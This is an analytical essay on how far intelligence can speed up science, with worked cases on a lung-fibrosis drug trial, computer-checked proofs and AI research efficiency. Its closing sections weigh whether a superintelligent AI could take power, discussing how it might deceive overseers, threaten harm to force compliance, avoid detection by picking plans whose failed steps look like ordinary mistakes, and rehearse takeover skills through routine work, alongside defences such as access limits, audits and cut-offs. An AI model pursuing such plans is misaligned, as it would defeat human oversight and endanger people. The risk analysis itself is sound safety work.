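### Five limits on intelligence

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good very capable AI could do. He imagined millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He expected its effect to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. A research project may gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

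Amodei listed five things that could hold such an AI back. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on living cells can go only as fast as the cells do. Data can be scarce, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too little evidence to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already can. People impose limits through their laws and habits. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

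He expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time. It might replace slow animal experiments with quicker ones in a dish, or help build an instrument that collects the missing data. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

A simple formula shows why waiting matters so much. If a project takes n rounds of experiments, and each round takes a time h to think about and a time w to produce a result, then

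total time = n × (h + w)

Suppose each of three projects takes people ten rounds, with ten days of thinking per round.

| Project | Wait for each result | Total time for people | If thinking takes no time | If the AI also needs half as many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | 30 minutes | 100 days | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Cell experiment | 3 weeks | 310 days | 210 days | 105 days |
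| Crop trial | 1 year | 10.3 years | 10 years | 5 years |

Instant thinking makes the proof hundreds of times faster but saves only about three months on the crop trial. To shorten the trial much further, the AI would have to learn more from each harvest or avoid waiting for one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled that day, and that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop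 the language and its mathematical library, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), having confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof followed six months of very fast progress. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI first solved a fairly famous problem in May. It then solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

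Theoretical computer science has moved quickly too. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed solving it takes roughly n² steps, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduced the power from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), appeared the same month. For a list of a million numbers, this cuts the steps by only about 1%, so the result matters for theory but won't make software noticeably faster.

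Quick checking explains only part of this progress. Mathematics also requires no laboratory or permission from a regulator. And the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved for 167 years mainly because nobody had the right ideas, so more intelligence could help a lot there.

Even in mathematics, some of the steps after a proof are slow. Before paying its $1 million prize for a proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Mathematicians also still have to work out what new ideas the proof's 17 million lines contain.

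### A drug that has to wait for patients

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within a few years of diagnosis. At the end of 2019, AI software at the company Insilico Medicine identified the protein TNIK as a promising target. Other AI software then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company chose a drug candidate after about 18 months.

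Testing has taken much longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company asks for approval. At a briefing described in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said of the years after a drug candidate is chosen, "After that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." If the drug succeeds, the company hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years after it found the target. AI-assisted discovery took 18 months, about 14% of that time, so even instantaneous discovery would save relatively little.

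The company's schedule for the last four years shows where the time goes.

| Stage | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 months | More hospitals, or a drug strong enough to test on fewer people |
| Treating the last patient for 52 weeks | 12 months | An earlier sign of whether the drug works |
| Producing the first results | 1 month | Faster analysis |
| Applying for approval | 3 months | Faster writing and checking |
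| Waiting for the regulator's decision | 6 months | A faster regulator |

Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals, so each has to enrol one patient every four months. With 200 hospitals enrolling at the same rate, enrolment would take six and a half months. Making the drug twice as effective would save about as much time, since the trial would need only a quarter as many patients, though regulators might want more to look for side effects. But even with faster enrolment and no paperwork, the trial would take about a year and a half, mostly because treatment lasts 52 weeks.

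Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. He points out that COVID vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in nine months. A superintelligence that designed much better drugs could therefore shorten trials without changing any rules.

Insilico Medicine can't safely skip the wait, though. It reports that lung capacity improved by 98.4 millilitres after 12 weeks in an earlier trial, but a trial that short can't show whether the benefit lasts a year. *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for the disease have failed in late-stage trials over the past decade.

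### Code that has to wait for people

Computers can test code within seconds, but people still decide whether to release and use it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers, compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but the total use of new apps didn't rise.

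Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. In a simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration,

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to 1.24, while unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26.

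A company could remove much of this bottleneck by letting AI review and release the code too, at the risk of releasing more bugs. But the company can't make people use the product. The share of new apps that never attracted even a modest number of users rose, though Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or people were slow to discover them.

### Learning more from each experiment

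An AI can also save time by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research tasks, such as training a language model or choosing its training data. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

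The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it needs about 17 hours of experiments to match an expert's 40. Each of the model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

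This is good evidence that intelligence can reduce how much experimenting a project needs. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, where scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes. In a further test on four of the tasks, they hid the scores and the exact scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, this test isolates the value of clear feedback better than a comparison between mathematics and medicine, which differ in many other ways.

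The models also had weaknesses that would matter more when experiments are slow. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. One leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. A researcher who can run only one experiment a year can lose a year by following up a lucky result.

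A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate how much error random variation makes unavoidable. The best models had closed about half the gap between this minimum error and the error from simply guessing that the score would be the same as last time. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

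### Simulations and robot laboratories

A good simulator can replace many real experiments. Fusion researchers can train a plasma controller in simulation because they know the physics well, but nobody has an equally reliable simulator of a human lung. For rentosertib, Ren and colleagues used data on individual cells from patients' lungs to simulate what would happen if TNIK stopped working, and the results supported their choice of target. But they still had to make and test the molecules. Laboratory tests showed that early versions blocked TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and that liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team redesigned them.

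Amodei hopes AI will build much better models of cells, animals and eventually people. Researchers could test such a model against the results of thousands of past trials without waiting for new ones. They would find it harder to know whether to trust the model on a drug unlike any in those trials, which is where it would save the most time.

Robots can shorten the time between experiments by working through the night and starting the next experiment as soon as the last one ends. Insilico runs its drug programmes through an automated laboratory in Suzhou, China, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. But automation doesn't make cells in a dish divide any faster.

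Fast experiments are also of little use if their results are misread. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results the next year and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab's software had misidentified most of them, and the rest were already known.

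### Many experiments at once

Running experiments side by side can replace some of the rounds. In an invented example, a farmer wants to find the best of 1,024 possible amounts of fertiliser, and each test plot shows only whether its amount was too high or too low. With one plot, she can halve the remaining possibilities each season. With k plots, she can divide them by k + 1, so

seasons needed = log(1,024) / log(k + 1)

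| Plots each season | Seasons needed | Total plots used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

An AI with enough land could therefore finish in one season what would take a farmer with one plot ten years. It would use about a hundred plots and would still have to wait for one harvest.

This works because the farmer can list all the possibilities in advance. A plant breeder, by contrast, has to wait for this year's plants to grow before she can cross the best ones, no matter how many fields she has. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many of them at once. But some systems offer little chance to experiment in parallel. A central bank has only one national economy, so it can't try ten interest rates at once.

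### Delays that thought can't remove

It can be hard to tell in advance which delays can't be shortened. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking might have saved many of those years.

Even a growing season can be shortened. Plant scientists can grow up to six generations of wheat a year by keeping lamps on for 22 hours a day. This speeds up breeding, but they still have to grow the new variety in fields to see how it copes with drought and pests. If a bad drought comes only once a decade, they may have to wait for one or create one artificially.

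A disease also takes time to run its course. Doctors can sometimes use an early marker, such as a protein in the blood, to guess whether a treatment will work. The rentosertib trial will collect data on patients' proteins, which might help researchers find such a marker. But a marker can improve while patients get worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived heart attacks, because those heartbeats were a sign of a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs suppressed them, but a trial published in 1989 found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

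A superintelligence might choose better markers by understanding the disease more fully. But confirming that a marker predicts survival requires following patients until enough of them have died or clearly outlived expectations. That could take decades for a drug meant to slow ageing.

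## Would limits on prediction stop a superintelligent AI from taking power?

An AI might be able to take power even if it couldn't speed up a drug trial or foresee a recession, because taking power may not require either. People who disagree about this often have different abilities in mind. Perfect foresight, which Laplace imagined, means knowing in detail how events will unfold. Lasting control of a complex world means keeping an economy or a society close to a chosen course for years. Winning a conflict means getting one's way against particular opponents.

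William of Normandy conquered England in 1066 although he could predict very little. He couldn't forecast the weather in the Channel, and reportedly waited weeks for a favourable wind. He won the decisive battle in a day, then spent years putting down revolts before he had firm control.

### Long plans in a chaotic world

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) begins with a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI locked in a box says something to a visitor, which slightly changes the tone of voice she uses with the next person she meets. This starts a long chain of events that ends with the AI having the means to kill everyone. No intelligence could plan this, because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. The weather record strongly supports this. A storm is much easier to follow than the effects of a tone of voice,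 yet after 70 years of computer forecasting, nobody can say where a storm will be in a month.

Chaos may also limit how well anyone can predict a person. Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts report that when neurons behave chaotically, small errors typically grow substantially in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would soon stop matching the original in its chaotic parts, so an AI couldn't test thousands of sentences on a copy of a guard to find one that would make him open the door. They conclude that a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over someone, though they accept that nobody knows how much of the brain's behaviour is chaotic.

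Limits on predicting people probably matter less in practice than they seem to. A commuter will probably catch her usual train tomorrow, even though nobody can predict her exact thoughts a second ahead. A persuader who needs only some of the guards to give in, some of the time, can rely on how people usually react. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives poker and war as examples of fields where skill improves average results even though nobody can guarantee a win. He also cites research in which a program judged people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends did.

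An agent that can't follow a long chain of events can also choose a shorter one. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, calls this changing the problem. Warehouse robots are worse than people at finding their way around, so engineers put barcodes on the floor. An AI that couldn't predict how a rumour would spread could write directly to the person it wanted to reach, then write again if she didn't reply. The controllers in the Lorenz experiments kept a chaotic system on one wing for more than 25 times the length of their forecasts by correcting it repeatedly. This is strong evidence that chaos doesn't rule out control when the controller can keep measuring and acting. An AI that gets only one chance to speak before people cut it off can't make repeated corrections.

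People have landed on the Moon and wiped out smallpox in a chaotic world, so chaos doesn't make planning hopeless. It would protect people from a superintelligence only if they had already found nearly all the useful regularities. Sotala points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory, so how predictable a field looks depends partly on the observer. The steady gains in forecasting since then support him, although they have extended forecasts by only about a day per decade.

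Surprises needn't favour the weaker side either. Sotala, drawing on work by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, notes that superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee shocks such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. But they could have predicted much of what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban with military action. An AI could gain from a shock that nobody foresaw if it worked out the consequences before its rivals did.

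### Do long-term goals reward intelligence less?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but argue that its advantage shrinks as goals become more distant. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can't judge a ten-year strategy until it has tried it. At long enough horizons, even the best analysts do no better than simple rules of thumb.

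Barak and Edelman therefore think it is misleading to compare a superintelligence with unaided people, because people will have powerful AI tools that pursue only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a part. They propose comparing a firm run entirely by AI with a firm that has a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

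As evidence, they give the scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests, which they take from research by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
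| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Leaders score lower than doctors, although many leaders earn more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

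AI Impacts objects that this pattern could appear even if intelligence matters a great deal for leaders. Suppose a job rewards intelligence and charisma equally, and the two are unrelated. People in the top 1% for the combination will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, compared with 2.7 for the top 1% in intelligence alone. The leaders score lower because few people are exceptional in both, and an AI might not face that trade-off. AI Impacts adds that finding good rules of thumb is difficult, so a chaotic field can still require a lot of skill.

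The table also shows that chief executives of large firms score higher than those of small ones, even though decisions at large firms presumably affect more people and reach further ahead. Barak and Edelman's theory doesn't predict this. In any case, the Swedish data are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range, because the differences they show between groups of people are smaller than one standard deviation.

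Barak and Edelman's argument has better support in economics. Forecasters looking a year ahead missed nearly every recession, and simple interest-rate rules worked better than complicated rules across different models. This is fairly strong evidence that sophisticated long-range analysis helps little in an economy.

But a long-term goal doesn't always need a long-range forecast. Eradicating smallpox took more than a decade, and health workers did it by repeatedly finding the next case and vaccinating the people around it. An AI could likewise divide a distant goal into short tasks, which Barak and Edelman expect it to excel at. They also thought it would be hard to train an AI to pursue long-term goals. If each step of a task has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will complete 50 steps in only 0.5% of its attempts, so it will have few successes to learn from. Developers can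 reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way.

How much people would gain from their AI tools depends on whether they still add anything to what the tools can do alone. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably no longer helps. Chess is a short-term task by their definition, so this doesn't refute their argument, but it shows that an advantage from teamwork can disappear.

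They also rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which would let a human leader judge her AI adviser's proposals. Checking worked well for the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis because a computer could verify every step. But nobody has exact rules for judging a ten-year strategy, as mathematicians do for proofs. The leader also needs honest AI advisers. If they shared the hostile AI's goals, she would have much less help than she thought. AI Impacts concludes that the gap between people with narrow AI and a superintelligence may be smaller than one might expect, but that Barak and Edelman haven't shown it is close to zero.

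### Can people withhold power?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide losing control of AI into two steps. AI first becomes more capable, and then it gains power. They expect the first step to continue indefinitely and want to prevent the second. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an AI's power depends on which tools it can use, and that people can decide this.

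They suggest borrowing methods from computer security and safety engineering. Organisations can give each AI system only the access its task requires, audit it regularly, and install cut-offs that stop it automatically when it exceeds a limit. They can also test it on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owner would switch it off before ever trusting it to run a factory.

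The record strongly supports the view that knowledge gives little control without the access needed to act on it. At Lake Mendocino, the permanent rules that let operators use forecasting research came 11 years after the research began. In the Congo, health workers knew that isolating Ebola patients quickly would slow the outbreak, but they often couldn't reach them in time.

However, the people in these cases respected the limits on what they could do. Institutions have also given in to pressure. In 1989 the Canadian government, fearing job losses, set the cod catch limit at nearly twice what its scientists advised. A government or company that depends on a profitable AI might ignore warnings in the same way.

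AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most eager users will set the pace of adoption, not cautious hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In the project's scenario, the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation, and the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the question is who could take power.

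AI Futures Project agrees that restrictions and monitoring are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail later. It compares ordinary computer security with defence against a foreign intelligence service. An office can stop most fraudsters with a spam filter because the filter isn't secretly on the fraudsters' side, the fraudsters can't spend a nation's budget attacking one office, and they can't change the laws against fraud. With a hostile superintelligence, all three conditions might fail. Intelligence agencies face opponents of this kind, so they also have to check whether their own staff are spies.

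Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining the inside of a system and using other AI systems to detect deception. Weather and fisheries can't test this claim, because storms and fish don't try to mislead anyone. The closest case is the Soviet factory manager who hid his factory's capacity from planners. That case suggests that a subordinate with better information can mislead an overseer for a long time, although the planners had no way to examine the manager's thoughts directly.

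### Does more intelligence keep paying?

An AI might overcome many of these obstacles if it could keep making itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement an AI could buy with each improvement it made. If each unit of improvement leads to k more units, then

total improvement = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

The total never exceeds 2 when k is 0.5, or 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, improvement continues until something else stops it. Yudkowsky describes three cases: a fizzle if k is below 1, faster growth of the whole economy if k is slightly above 1, and an intelligence explosion if k is much larger and the gains come quickly.

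He takes k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons each neutron goes on to produce. In the first artificial reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky suggests that having to build sensors and machines could slow an AI's growth as the late neutrons slowed the reactor. The rentosertib trial and the years it takes to judge a catch limit are strong evidence that such delays are real, though an AI rewriting its own software would avoid most of them.

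Yudkowsky also expects an AI to work around delays. He notes that most laboratories close at night and infers that their progress is limited by how fast researchers think. Particle accelerators and large telescopes, however, are tightly booked, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would make little extra progress. If slow instruments became the main obstacle, an AI would have more reason to invest in faster ones.

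The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that rapid growth could last. Good ideas become harder to find once researchers have had the easy ones. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. One slow step can also slow a whole process. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole job can become at most ten times as fast, however much the rest speeds up.

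Thorstad also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing power had brought only steady gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The history of weather forecasting supports him. But if he is right, it follows only that a superintelligence would be slow to arrive, or that no single AI would suddenly get far ahead of the others. A superintelligence could still be harmful once it existed.

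Steady gains can also mean different things in different tasks. If one chess player has a rating D points higher than another, her expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a program starts level with its opponent and gains 100 rating points a year while the opponent doesn't improve, it will score 64% after one year, 91% after four and 99.7% after ten. The opponent soon has almost no chance. A weather forecaster has no opponent to beat, so an extra day of range is worth only what people can do with it.

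Gwern makes a similar point about problems that become exponentially harder as they grow. Finding the shortest route through a huge number of cities may take an impossible amount of computing, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. An AI would only need better answers than its opponents, not perfect ones. Extra brain cells have probably brought diminishing returns in animals too, yet people have driven many other species to extinction.

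How close people are to the limit in any field is uncertain. AI Futures Project notes that in 1980 someone might have thought professional pundits were as good as political forecasters could get. Superforecasters later beat the pundits, and teams of superforecasters did better still. Past progress doesn't prove that there is much room left, but it makes a limit exactly at today's human level seem unlikely.

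### A small edge over an opponent

Irreducible error limits how accurate anyone can be. A contest, however, depends on how much better one side is than the other. Suppose an AI and a person both estimate tomorrow's price of a share, and whoever is closer wins. News that nobody could foresee typically moves the price by 10 points. The AI's estimate also has an avoidable error, typically 1 point, and the person's has one of 3 points. If all the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical totals are

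AI: √(10² + 1²) = 10.05

person: √(10² + 3²) = 10.44

The AI is less than 4% more accurate than the person and wins only about 54% of days. Its chance of having won more days than the person is 79% after 101 days and above 99% after 1,001 days. A high level of irreducible error therefore does little to protect the weaker side in a contest with many rounds.

In chess, where luck plays a smaller part, an advantage becomes decisive much sooner. Gwern calculates that the leading chess program of 2016 would have an expected score of 94% in each game against Magnus Carlsen at his best, and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

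An AI trying to take power might not be able to recover from mistakes, though, as a player can in a match. If people would shut it down at the first sign of an attempt, every step of its plan would have to work, and the same 94% would give it a much lower chance of success.

| Steps in the plan | Chance that all succeed, with no second chances | With one retry for each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 98% |
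| 20 | 29% | 93% |
| 50 | 5% | 84% |

The table assumes that failures are independent, that a retry works as often as a first attempt, and that nobody notices a failure in time to prevent the retry. Detecting failures early is therefore one of the most useful things defenders can do. An AI would have good reason to choose a plan with few steps, or one in which a failed step looked like an ordinary mistake.

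Weather, epidemics and ecosystems give hardly any evidence about contests of this kind, because they have no plans of their own. Betting markets are a closer comparison, because bots there compete with rivals, and a bot's profit shrinks quickly once a rival starts to correct a wrong price. Similarly, a superintelligence would gain much less from its abilities if its opponents had an AI nearly as good.

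### New levers and many copies

Most of the fields in this report had a fixed set of ways to intervene, but an AI might invent new ones. Vaccines, sterile screwworm flies and the route that took ISEE-3 to a comet are strong evidence that understanding a system can lead to new ways to intervene, and none of them required a long forecast of an economy or an epidemic. But Project Stormfury spent two decades on a method that couldn't weaken hurricanes, and cloud seeding still adds little water 80 years after its invention.

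The successes exploited a weakness in the system, such as the female screwworm's habit of mating only once. Nobody knows how many such weaknesses human societies have. An AI would need to find only one that was serious enough, and defenders might not know where to look. But defenders might need to block only one step of the AI's plan to stop it.

Success at one stage doesn't guarantee quick success at the next. In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that if an AI could work out the shapes of proteins by thought alone, it would probably be very soon followed by molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved predicting the shapes of single proteins, but nobody has yet built such machinery. This is only weak evidence, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence and designing a working machine is much harder than predicting the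 shape of a natural protein.

Unlike people, AI can also be copied. Gwern notes that producing a world-class Go player takes at least 15 years of training and millions of children to choose from, while copying a Go program takes only as long as copying a file. Copies would help most with work done by thinking, writing or talking online, and less where physical labor and equipment are scarce. A million copies could keep perfect records of an Ebola outbreak, but someone would still have to travel to the villages and care for the sick.

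Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging forecasts improves them only when the forecasters disagree, so a thousand identical systems with the same false belief would predict no better than one. An AI could reduce this problem by giving its copies different information and methods, but then they might not all keep cooperating with it.

### Damage needs less precision

People often damage systems they can't control. Montana's wildlife managers accidentally destroyed a salmon run by putting shrimp into nearby lakes to feed the fish. Canadian fleets ruined the northern cod within about 15 years of Canada taking control of most of the fishing grounds, and the commercial fishery then stayed closed for more than 30 years. An ecosystem or a city works only when many parts fit together, so it can fail in many ways. Ecology therefore gives strong evidence that the difficulty of steering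 a system does little to protect it from someone willing to harm it.

An AI could do harm without gaining power. If it relied on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, it would damage itself by wrecking the economy. It might threaten harm to make people comply, but that would work only if they believed the threat and preferred giving in to fighting back. An AI that could do without people would have less to lose from causing harm.

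An AI that took power would still have to keep control. The Soviet planners' difficulties suggest that running a whole modern economy from the centre would be very hard, even for a far better calculator, but the AI might not want a whole modern economy. The fusion network with the narrowest goal made its task easier by making the plasma rounder. Similarly, an AI that cared about only a few things could keep the parts of the economy it needed and let the rest collapse, in which case the difficulty of controlling a complex society would not protect people.

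### Opponents, consent and first attempts

People would change their behaviour if they realised what an AI was doing, and evidence from economics suggests that this could matter a lot. For example, extra inflation reduces unemployment only until workers come to expect it. Opponents in a conflict would go further by trying to make the AI's predictions wrong.

They could also act at random. In a game where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match, a player who tosses her coin wins half the time on average, however intelligent her opponent is. Guards who choose their patrol routes by rolling dice get some of the same protection. But randomness helps only when there are several good options, so a chess player who picks her moves at random will lose to almost anyone.

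An AI would also need resources and willing helpers, at least at first. Many American adults didn't get vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021 despite forecasts and free vaccines, even when refusing put their own lives at risk. This is moderate evidence that being right isn't enough to get people to agree. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could talk to each person separately for as long as it liked, or pay people to help. A bank clerk or a delivery driver can also help with a plan without knowing it exists.

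An AI's first attempt to take power might fail because its model of the world was wrong. When researchers searched an AI weather model for ways to stop heavy rain, one of their methods seems to have exploited the model's flaws instead. A takeover plan tested only in simulation could fail for the same reason, and the AI couldn't rehearse the whole plan on real people without risking detection. But it could practise many parts of the plan through ordinary work that a company might ask it to do, such as negotiating contracts, managing staff and finding security flaws. Each job would give it feedback from the real world.

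The shutdown experiments on the TCV tokamak show how much a few rehearsals can help. Early attempts exposed faults the planners hadn't allowed for, and every shutdown on the last day succeeded. But the researchers had been free to fail openly on the earlier days.
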